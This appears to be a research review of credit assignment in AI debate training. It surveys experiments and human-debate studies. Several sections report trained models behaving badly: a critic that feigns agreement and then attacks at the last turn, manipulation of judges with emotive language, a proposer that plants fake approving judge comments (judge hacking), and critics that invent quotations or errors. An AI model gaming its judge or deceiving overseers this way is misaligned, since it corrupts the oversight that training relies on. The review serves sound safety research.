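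Wells and colleagues based credit only on the outcome, with the separate baseline for each role described earlier. They report that small preliminary tests seemed to favour separate means for the two roles, but they give no figures. The main results come from one random seed, and 100 training steps cost roughly $250.

Proposal accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate versions did better than training a proposer without a critic and worse than training on the true answers. With the stronger judge, the curves were too close to rank, probably because that judge could recognise almost every correct proposal from the start.

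Meanwhile, in the four-turn debates with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to attack every proposal, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. It would often say in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab. The critic also swayed the stronger judge, but more slowly and less completely.

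The baseline can explain how proposals improved while the judge was rejecting correct ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones, and half the proposals are correct. The mean reward is then 0.125, so a correct proposal has an average advantage of +0.075 and a wrong one −0.075. A lenient judge that accepted 95% and 80% would give the same advantages. Training the proposer depends on the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong proposals, and the critic can lower the overall acceptance rate a long way without closing that gap. But low acceptance rates make the signal sparse. If each proposal in a group of eight has a 5% chance of being accepted, the judge rejects all eight about two-thirds of the time, and the proposer then learns nothing from that question.

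### Baiting, the last word or bad credit?

The back-stab resembles baiting because the critic makes its own position look worse before it recovers. But baiting invites an attack, whereas the critic here gives the proposer nothing to answer. These debaters also lacked the main incentive for baiting, because they were rewarded only for the verdict. Baiting earns extra credit when a scheme rewards changes in the judge's opinion during the debate.

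As an invented example of what each scheme would reward, suppose the judge's probability is 0.70 after the proposal, rises to 0.80 when the critic agrees, stays at 0.80 after the proposer's second turn, and falls to 0.20 after the final attack. The credits are from the critic's side.

| Scheme | First turn: agreement | Last turn: attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only credit, baseline 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
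| Prefix difference, that turn only | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Prefix differences, all turns until the verdict | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| Fixed-prefix resampling | 0 if other first turns would also have led to 0.20 | positive if the other last turns would have done worse |

Outcome-only credit reinforces the false agreement as strongly as the attack that won the debate. The critic might have learned to agree for at least two reasons. Agreement may help it win, for instance by leading the proposer to waste its rebuttal, in which case every scheme that rewards only better verdicts will teach it. Or the last turn may decide the debate whatever the critic wrote first, so the agreement gets credit only because it shares the reward. The agreement would then be routine in the sense of Pernot and Retault, and its average contribution to the update would be zero.

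Resampling the critic's first turn and comparing critiques that agree with critiques that attack could distinguish between these explanations. The published results do not include such a test.

The credit scheme can therefore explain, at most, the agreement. Every scheme in the table rewards a final attack that beats its alternatives, because the attack did change the verdict. The problem there is that emotive language could sway the judge, and the turn order left that language unanswered. Wells and colleagues also blame the critic's advantage of moving last, as well as the practice of rewarding the critic for a rejection even when the proposal is right.

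They suggest having both sides write their final statements simultaneously, which would remove the last-mover advantage, or penalising the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. The penalty requires someone to decide whether the critique was spurious, and if the same weak judge decides, the proposer gains a reason to call every critique spurious.

### One random turn at a time

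The largest of these experiments, which Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, uses an outcome-only reward, so the proposer's rebuttal gets the same reward as its solution. It still assigns credit more precisely than that rule would alone, because the trainer applies fixed-prefix resampling to one randomly chosen turn per question. The trainer plays each version of that turn to the end once, and only those versions update the model.

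When the rebuttal is chosen, all its versions answer the same critique of the same proposal. This solves the problem, described in the first section, that rebuttals in separate debates have no common starting point.

The scheme also takes fairly little compute. With eight versions (the real number is unpublished), a three-turn debate requires 24 turns if the proposal is chosen, 17 if the critique is, and 10 if the rebuttal is, or 17 on average. Eight separate debates always require 24. However, the scheme updates the model on only eight of the turns it generates.

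If the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean from each reward, the scheme trains the same behaviour as outcome-only credit. A debater's gradient is the sum of one term per turn. When each of three turns is picked with probability one-third, the average gradient is one-third of that sum, so the updates are smaller but point in the same direction on average. The choice of scheme then affects the noise in the updates but not what the debaters are rewarded for, so either scheme would reinforce a bad habit that reliably wins verdicts.

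Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm and don't describe how it converts rewards into advantages, so we don't know whether the condition holds. The algorithm might divide by the group's standard deviation or by the length of a turn, and either step would change what training favours. People outside Google DeepMind therefore can't tell exactly what credit each turn received.

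Random selection also means that only half the questions in two-turn debate, and a third in three-turn debate, train the proposal, which is the only turn they deploy. They give this as one reason debate is slower to reach its peak accuracy. The other is the learning rate, which had to be a quarter of the one used in the runs without a critic to keep training stable.

### What the critic added

The model being trained was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them by itself. The model solved slightly fewer at first but soon passed the judge.

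| Reward from | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 3 | 0.726 | 0.717 |
| The judge, after a critique | 4 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| The true answers | 1 | 0.773 | 0.759 |

Adding a critic raised the peak by about 2 points, or 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate is better at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is too confident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent. The four debate runs also had different word limits or prompts, and the comparison with true answers is based on a single run.

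After accuracy peaked, the model trained without a critic kept earning more reward from the judge while its accuracy fell. This was clearly judge hacking, in which a model wins verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors. The model learned to insert comments into its solutions that read as if the judge or an approving critic had written them. Around 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Avoiding this decline is the more valuable result, because someone who trains on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy peaks.

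None of this tests a way of dividing credit. The model without a critic writes only one turn, so there is no credit to split between turns. The two conditions also differ in what the judge reads, so the critique could have improved the verdicts under almost any credit scheme.

The results suggest that speaking last isn't enough to make the judge unreliable. The critic spoke last in these two-turn debates, as it did in those of Wells and colleagues, yet the judge remained reliable. One difference is that critiques here had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, while the debaters of Wells and colleagues could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit on the critic. At 150 words the critic already used more bold type and emphatic language and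 occasionally dominated the debate, though accuracy held. However, 50 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues point out another difference between the two experiments. Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its questions before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting the length of its reasoning. A critic that sees mostly correct proposals has few real errors to find, so it has more to gain from inventing them.

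The opponent's changing behaviour was less of a problem than it might have been. Kenton and colleagues checked whether the debaters were still improving by matching proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Proposers improved against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved against a fixed proposer for about the first 25%. After that, there was little consistent progress and no sign that the two were cycling through strategies in response to each other. Credit measured against the current opponent would therefore have stayed roughly valid for a while, at least in the later part of training.

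Preliminary runs with a frozen critic, which doesn't learn, and others that allowed draws gave results similar to or worse than training without a critic.

### Why the concessions disappeared

The critics' early concessions became rare even though the standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. A second prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic not to suggest that it was correct. After training, critics behaved the same way under both prompts. They pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, or quibbled over the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether a number had to be real.

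Such quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but they didn't need a majority to earn more credit than concessions. Suppose the trainer samples eight critiques of one correct proposal. Four concede and win no votes. The other four quibble, and each wins one vote out of eight, for a reward of 0.125. The mean reward is 0.0625, so each quibble gets a credit of +0.06 and each concession −0.06. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the credits become +1 and −1, the same as if the quibbles had won every vote. Critics can keep making honest concessions only if the judge is so reliable that it never votes for an objection to a correct proposal.

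The same pressure produced the credit of −0.25 for a concession in the earlier calculation. Debaters can hardly have piggybacked on concessions often late in training, because there were few left to quote.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, so long as the proposals get better. They compare it to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible whatever the facts. But they worry that so much of the critic's effort went into capital letters and claims of irrefutable flaws instead of pointing out actual mistakes.

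Two further experiments that used the true answers suggest that poor credit assignment wasn't what kept the critic from finding those mistakes. In both, a frozen model wrote the proposals and only the critic learned. When the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying a proposal as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When it was rewarded only if its critique led the judge to the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The critic wrote only one turn in each experiment, so there was no credit to divide. It evidently could recognise errors, but the judge didn't respond reliably when it pointed them out. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy, or that it was too reluctant to change its mind. Splitting credit more precisely would not fix either problem, though it could average out some of the noise.

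In other runs, training overrode a dishonest prompt only when following it reduced the reward. Proposers instructed to give a wrong answer and hide the error started with low accuracy but recovered to nearly the usual peak. They had learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was the easier way to win. With a weakened judge, a critic instructed to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and it earned reward because the judge kept believing them.

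### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, whose verdicts already stayed reliable without one. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly with a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to the standard judge's with a critique alone, even though fewer of the updates trained the proposal.

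In the debates behind this improvement, critics facing the weakened judge made up quotations from the proposal or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. Proposers used capital letters and made accusations of their own in their rebuttals. Both sides evidently tried to sway the judge this way even though it had instructions to ignore persuasive language and who had spoken last. Still, the judge's short evaluations dealt more with the mathematics than they did when the critic had the last word. A rebuttal that exposes an invented quotation may be useful even when it is rude.

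This result doesn't show that resampling handled the third turn well, because the rebuttal adds new information as well as another turn to credit. Longer debates can also slow learning, as Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026. They named harder credit assignment as one possible cause, but their ablations better supported another explanation for the main effect.

### Separate scores for every subclaim

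All the debaters so far had to infer the value of each turn from a verdict on the whole debate. Another approach is to build separate scores into the game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol that suits this approach, although it was designed to solve another problem.

In some debates, a debater defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims, and the opponent picks one to challenge. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both sides know that one must be false. Prover-estimator debate doesn't require the opponent to find it. The prover splits the claim, the opponent, called the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, and the prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability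 it says is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to check. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and the prover has no particular probability to object to.

In the counting example, the prover might split its answer of 40 into three parts: 50 of the numbers are divisible by 2, 20 are divisible by 5, and 10 are divisible by both. If the estimator gave the parts probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, an honest prover would pick the third and say 0.60 is too low.

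Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can split the claim stably, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't have a large effect on the whole claim. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation, whether or not the split is stable. A July 2026 revision corrected the original definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem. The proofs concern what good players can achieve and don't guarantee that training will produce such players.

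In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator against each other. The two were separate copies of a Llama model, first with 1 billion parameters and later with 3 and 8 billion. They debated whether an answer to a question about a long passage was correct. A stronger model served as the oracle, checking the last subclaim several times and deciding by majority.

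Only one of the two players received separate credit. The estimator got a penalty for each subclaim, the Brier score

(y − p)²,

where p is its probability and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. A probability of 0.60 for a true subclaim costs 0.16. The prover learned with GRPO from its reward for the whole episode, which was meant to encourage both correct answers and subclaims on which the estimator was wrong.

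Neither player improved much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without a steady trend, and its accuracy stayed around 0.6, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the subclaims were true. In a sample debate after training, all its probabilities were near 0.5. An estimator that always answers 0.5 is penalized exactly 0.25 per subclaim, whether the subclaim is true or false, so this is a safe choice for a model that can't tell which are true. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

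Those drifting subclaims may have spoiled the separate scores. The oracle checks the subclaim at the end of a debate, and its decision also sets the labels of the claims above it. Suppose the prover splits "the answer is 40" into a vague statement about even numbers, and the debate ends there. The statement may be true even if 40 is the wrong answer. An estimator that had correctly rated the original claim as unlikely could then be penalised. Separate credit depends on accurate labels, and Guan and Hou found the oracle's rewards only weakly related to correctness.

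Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that the failure is structural and that the theory's incentives don't translate into something gradient-based training can learn. The prover was updated only about 20 times, once every five rounds over 100 rounds of training, and its outputs barely moved away from those of the original model. It seems to have learned almost nothing, rather than a bad strategy. The small change also suggests that the original model already produced the incoherent subclaims, so the reward for confusing the estimator may not have caused them. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among their limitations, and any of these might be enough to explain the failure.

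The results compare the trained system only with an untrained version. A comparison with the same system trained only on the final outcome might have shown whether the separate scores helped or hurt. Guan and Hou recommend first training the estimator on subclaims that a program can check, before pairing it with a prover that learns. If the estimator still failed with reliable labels, noisy supervision would no longer be a plausible explanation.

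## Evidence from debates in which no model is trained

When a training run fails, it is hard to tell whether a turn was useless or the model just didn't learn from it. Researchers who don't train the models avoid this problem. They can replay one debate thousands of times, or remove turns and ask the judge for a new verdict. These experiments measure how turns affect verdicts, but they can't show what debaters would learn if rewarded for that effect. Human debates add another kind of evidence, since people already know some ways to win.

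### Searching a tree of replies

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment built a tree of possible debates for each of 28 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read each debate and judged whether the solution was correct. Its verdict was the probability it gave to "yes" over "no". Each question took about 52,500 debater calls and cost about $500, twice what Wells and colleagues paid for 100 training steps with a much smaller model.

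The researchers imitated training by best-of-N selection, in which a debater draws N versions of a turn and keeps the one that does best with the judge. With N = 1 there is no selection, and a larger N stands for more training. Since a turn's value depends on the replies to it, the calculation starts at the end of the debate:

1. For each critique, find the expected verdict if the proposer picks the best of N rebuttals.
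2. For each solution, use those values to find the expected verdict if the critic picks the most damaging of N critiques.
3. Use the results to find how often the proposer would pick each solution, and check how often the chosen solution is correct.

A small tree shows the steps. The four critiques of P1 in the earlier resampling example led to verdicts of 0.60, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.80. Suppose the model also wrote a proposal that wrongly answers 30 because it never adds back the multiples of ten, and three of its four critiques miss the error. Each critique has one rebuttal, so the first step is trivial.

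| Proposal | Verdicts after its four critiques | Average | Critic picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (correct) | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 30 (wrong) | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

If a critic draws two of the four critiques, with replacement, and keeps the stronger, it keeps the strongest of the four with probability 7/16 and the others with probabilities 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, in decreasing order of strength. The last column uses these probabilities as weights. The critic's selection makes the correct proposal look better than the wrong one, reversing their order without selection. A proposer that also keeps the better-looking of two draws therefore picks the correct answer 75% of the time when the critic selects, compared with 25% when it doesn't.

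Rebuttals work the same way with the roles reversed. If half the rebuttals to C1 end at 0.60 and half at 0, as in an earlier example, the average is 0.30, but a proposer that keeps the better of two rebuttals averages 0.45.

This is fixed-prefix resampling with a stronger opponent. Ordinary resampling averages over the opponent's replies when it values a turn, so a bluff that only a good critic would expose keeps most of its credit. In the tree, the bluff loses credit if one of the sampled critiques exposes it and the critic is selective enough to choose that critique.

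### Results by task

The questions were programming contest problems, visual grid puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sonnet solved each question in at most 60% of its attempts.

| | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Lean proofs (miniF2F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer selected by the judge, no critic | accuracy falls as the win rate rises | accuracy rises by about 20 points | signs of judge hacking |
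| Adding a critique | accuracy rises | accuracy rises | accuracy rises |
| Adding a rebuttal | accuracy rises further | accuracy rises further | accuracy falls, win rate rises |
| Selecting the strongest critiques or rebuttals | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| More thinking for the proposer instead of a debate | worse than debate | worse than debate | better than debate |

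The most important result for dividing credit is the harm that rebuttals did on Lean proofs. Rebuttals made the judge more favourable to the proposer, but the winning solutions got worse. The prompt forbade the proposer to concede, so when an objection was valid, the proposer had to argue that a broken proof worked. Prefix differences, leave-one-out credit and resampling would all reward such a rebuttal, because it moved the verdict in the proposer's favour.

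Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference to the proposals' average accuracy on any task. This is only weak evidence that critics don't need training, because accuracy on programming and grid puzzles was already near its ceiling once the debate had a rebuttal. Selection also makes the estimate depend on a few extreme critiques, which adds noise, and Arcadia Alignment concludes that the method can't detect small gains.

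Critic selection helped on five of the ten programming questions, where strong critiques contained a numerical counterexample and weak ones didn't. On another question, even the strongest critiques contained none, and selection made the proposals worse.

One of the successful counterexamples contained an error. The solution used a formula for the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For two arms of length one, starting from the centre, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6, and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. The strongest critique arrived at 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's score dropped to 0. The right answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first tip and on average four more to reach the other. The critique was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong.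 A credit scheme based on verdicts would reward the whole message, including the wrong calculation.

### Many critiques or the strongest one

Sampling more critiques can help because a trainer can average over them for a less noisy estimate of how well a solution holds up, or search them for the most damaging one. A follow-up analysis posted with the Arcadia Alignment results measured the two effects separately. Averaging had a large effect, but searching for the strongest critique added very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

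A simple model may explain why. Suppose a critique convinces the judge 20% of the time if the solution is wrong and 5% of the time if it is correct. With one critique each, a correct solution outranks a wrong one about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half. With ten critiques each, this rises to 75% if only the most damaging critique counts and to 84% if all ten are averaged. With fifty each, the most damaging critique would convince the judge to reject 92% of correct solutions.

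In the small tree, selection did better than averaging because the most damaging critique was true. How well selection works therefore depends on how often a false critique convinces the judge, and a critic with more critiques to choose from is more likely to find one that does. For fixed-prefix resampling, these results suggest that playing out each turn several times and averaging the verdicts is more useful than looking for the strongest possible reply, at least with critics and judges like these.

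The search also differs from training in ways that could hide problems. It selects turns separately for each question, so a habit that works on every question, such as the emotive language that Wells and colleagues observed, can't build up across questions. The debaters also had no private reasoning, to save money. Critics often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that could think before speaking might benefit more from selection.

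### Removing the later turns

Researchers can also test a turn by leaving it out. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model, the proposer, write a solution and a critic state whether it agreed. Both debaters then wrote two rebuttals, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three comparison conditions, the judge read only the solution, the solution and the critic's opening, or the solution followed by the proposer's unopposed speeches.

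The comparison removes only the end of the debate, so it avoids the broken transcripts that leave-one-out credit produces. The solutions were also generally the same in each condition.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics, for a total of eight combinations of models and tasks. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and wrong solutions. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table shows how much each part of the transcript changed that score.

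| Task | Debater / judge | Critic's opening, added to the solution | Rebuttals, added to both | Proposer's speeches with no critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +0.177 | +0.010 | +0.047 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +0.140 | +0.012 | −0.006 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +0.068 | −0.019 | −0.106 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | −0.023 | +0.019 | −0.068 |
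| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0 | −0.050 | −0.084 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +0.185 | −0.013 | +0.031 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | −0.016 | +0.018 | −0.012 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.023 | −0.013 | +0.012 |
| **Average** | | **+0.069** | **−0.005** | **−0.023** |

Wherever the benefit was large, nearly all of it came from the critic's opening. The rebuttals changed the score by at most 0.05 in either direction and by almost nothing on average. Without a critic, the proposer's further speeches made the judge worse on all the mathematics combinations, because they persuaded it to accept wrong answers.

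An average near zero could mean that rebuttals rarely changed a verdict, or that they changed many verdicts for better and for worse. Elasky and colleagues found both when they compared verdicts question by question in the first five combinations they tested, all on grid puzzles and programming. With the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. With the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, they changed 132 of 988 verdicts, mostly from rejecting the solution to accepting it. The error rate fell by only 0.2 points, so about 67 of those changes must have corrected a mistake and about 65 introduced one.

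The same calculation for all five combinations gives 239 changed verdicts, of which about 123 became right and 116 became wrong. A rebuttal that changed the verdict was barely more likely to have corrected the judge than to have misled it. Some of the changes may be unrelated to the rebuttals, since a judge model can give different verdicts on the same transcript.

### What this means for paying late turns

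If most rebuttals can't change the verdict, they are close to routine in Pernot and Retault's sense, and resampling them would mostly produce the same verdict. A trainer who resamples one random turn per question, as Kenton and colleagues do, could choose rebuttals less often and proposals and critiques more often.

A more precise scheme for splitting credit would give large credits to the few rebuttals that changed a verdict, but nearly half of those changes were for the worse. With a judge like Qwen3-4B, more accurate credit would mostly teach the debaters what sways it.

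The credit for a critique also depends heavily on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues gave the same programming debates by the Qwen3.5-122B debaters to a judge of the debaters' own size, the value of the critic's opening fell from 0.185 to 0.046 because the stronger judge needed the critiques less. A simpler prompt for the original judge lowered the value to 0.101. These numbers measure the judge's score over many debates, not one debate's verdict, but any credit calculated from the judge's verdicts depends on the judge in the same way.

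Judges also tended to follow critics who were wrong. Elasky and colleagues report that the gpt-oss judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges copying a critic who is better at spotting errors. If so, a critique may earn credit for the side it took, regardless of its arguments.

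This evidence does not show that a trainer can drop rebuttals. The critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win, so they had little reason to lie and a rebuttal had little to expose. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates without training for a similar reason. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped once trained critics faced a weak judge and began to invent quotations.

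A rebuttal can matter even if deleting it never changes a verdict. Suppose a critic stops inventing quotations because the proposer would expose them. The finished debates then contain no invented quotations, so the rebuttals have nothing to correct and their leave-one-out credit is zero. If the trainer removed rebuttals from the game, the critic could start inventing quotations again. Deleting turns from finished transcripts can't measure this deterrent effect, because the other turns stay the same.

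### Who wins a public debate

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studies 108 debates from the American series *Intelligence Squared*. Two teams of experts argue over a motion, the audience votes before and after, and the team whose vote share grows more wins. The average debate has 117 turns and about 12,800 words, so credit is far harder to assign than in a three-turn debate.

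The researchers looked for words that one side introduced during the open discussion and the other side then used at least twice. There were about ten such words per debate. Winners adopted more of their opponents' words than losers did (p < 0.01).

The winners were mostly attacking, though this could look like piggybacking. Annotators checked a sample of 50 of these words and found that the other side had challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in 7, while 4 were unclear. In the remaining 13, the two sides were not really discussing the same point, so the measure is rough.

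A model that used this and similar measures of how ideas moved between the teams picked the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Word and turn counts predicted the winner no better than chance. Laughter and applause predicted the winner 60% of the time, but only 105 debates had a winner, so a gap of a few points means little.

A link between answering the opponent and winning doesn't show that the answers caused the wins. A team with the stronger case may find its opponents' points easier to attack, and a team whose opponents make poor points has more to attack. In both cases the team would answer more points and win more often, even if the audience ignored those exchanges. To measure how much credit an answer deserves, a researcher would need to compare what happens when the same team, at the same moment in the debate, answers the point and when it doesn't.

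Rewarding this behaviour directly could also destroy the correlation, because debaters would learn to repeat the opponent's words, which is easy and proves nothing.

### Replies that changed someone's mind

Unlike debates, some online discussions include a reader who states which message was convincing. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a mark called a delta and explain why. *Changing Views*, a 2019 study of the forum, notes that nobody can otherwise directly infer which chain of arguments was persuasive.

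Tan, Niculae and colleagues analysed 18,363 of these discussions in *Winning Arguments* (2016) and kept another 2,263 for testing. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The same pattern appeared among first-time posters, so experienced users replying early can't fully explain it.

Challengers who exchanged a few replies with the original poster were more likely to earn a delta. But those who wrote five replies succeeded only about once in 3,000 cases, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more succeeded.

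Late replies can succeed less often without being less persuasive, because an exchange usually runs long when the earlier replies have failed. Suppose 30% of posters are open to persuasion, and each reply convinces an open-minded poster half the time. The first reply succeeds with 15% of all posters. By the fifth, most of the open-minded posters have already awarded a delta and left, and the reply succeeds with only 1.3% of those who remain. The success rate falls by more than 90% even though every reply is equally persuasive, so the decline alone is not a good reason for a trainer to give late turns little credit.

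Tan and colleagues came closer to measuring credit when they compared replies to the same post. They matched each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one whose opening reply used similar words, giving 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing. This resembles fixed-prefix resampling, since both challengers were answering the same post. The successful replies tended to be longer and calmer, and to use more content words absent from the original post. Measures of overlap with the original post identified the successful reply 65.1% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a model that used only the reply's words.

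The match is imperfect, however. Different people wrote the two replies, the poster may have read them in a different order, and other messages in the discussion may have helped persuade the poster. Resampling from one model removes these differences. Tan and colleagues state that they don't claim a causal explanation for any of their findings.

Simply choosing the longer opening reply was right about 60% of the time. Longer replies may contain better arguments, or people may mistake length for quality. If a trainer rewarded length because of this result, debaters could become long-winded, like the critics in the preliminary runs of Kenton and colleagues.

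Even a delta doesn't fully solve the credit assignment problem. It marks the reply after which the poster acknowledged a change of mind, but an earlier reply may have raised the doubt that the later one confirmed, as in the quoted concession.

### Evasion by human debaters

The forum's rules require posters to be open to persuasion. At OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, set up a harder test in which one debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other a wrong one, before judges who didn't know the answer. The researchers wanted judges to pick the honest debater more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early debates without a fixed structure didn't work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them.

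The dishonest debaters found several ways to avoid losing. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, stalled and asked a new question. A debater could also use a term ambiguously, with "the iceberg" meaning the ice and the air inside it when defending one step, and only the ice in the next.

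These are observations from a team that kept changing its rules as problems appeared, so they show that the tactics exist but not how often they work. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the rule that answered each one:

| Tactic or problem | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers and steering away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and the next round covers only one of them |
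| Claims that are each true but misleading together | The opponent can make the overall implication the subject of the next round |
| Changing the meaning of a term later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater from the moment it used the term |
| Asking the same question again and again | A debater pays a small part of its score to continue the debate |

These rules change the game without changing how credit is divided among turns. The debaters had a reason to evade questions as long as evasion helped them win, so even a perfect division of the verdict among their turns would have rewarded evasion.

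The penalty for continuing is the most direct answer to stalling because it penalizes whoever prolongs the debate. It has to be small, since it also penalizes an honest debater who needs another round. The saved copy of a debater at an earlier point is easier to provide for a language model than for a person. The human debaters needed workarounds, such as bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. A trainer who resamples a model's turns already restores debaters to earlier points.

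Barnes and Christiano also changed the final score, replacing a reward for winning with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. A reward for winning favours overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who gives it 99.99% will look more accurate than an honest one 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic rule, for example, the honest debater scores −0.098 on average and the overconfident one −0.184, because the rule heavily penalises the rare mistake. No way of splitting a reward for winning among the turns could remove the incentive to be overconfident, because it comes from the reward itself.

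Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after all these changes. Barnes and Christiano illustrate them with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to be composite but that nobody in their example can factor. A dishonest debater could deny that it has prime factors by claiming that it has none below some value X and none above it. An honest debater who could always tell which claim was false would be able to factor the number.

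The same difficulty limits resampling. Suppose one of 1,000 steps in an argument is wrong, and the honest debater can only guess which. If a trainer samples eight objections, each to a random step, the chance that any of them targets the wrong step is about 0.8%. All eight nearly always fail, so the debater learns nothing about where to look.
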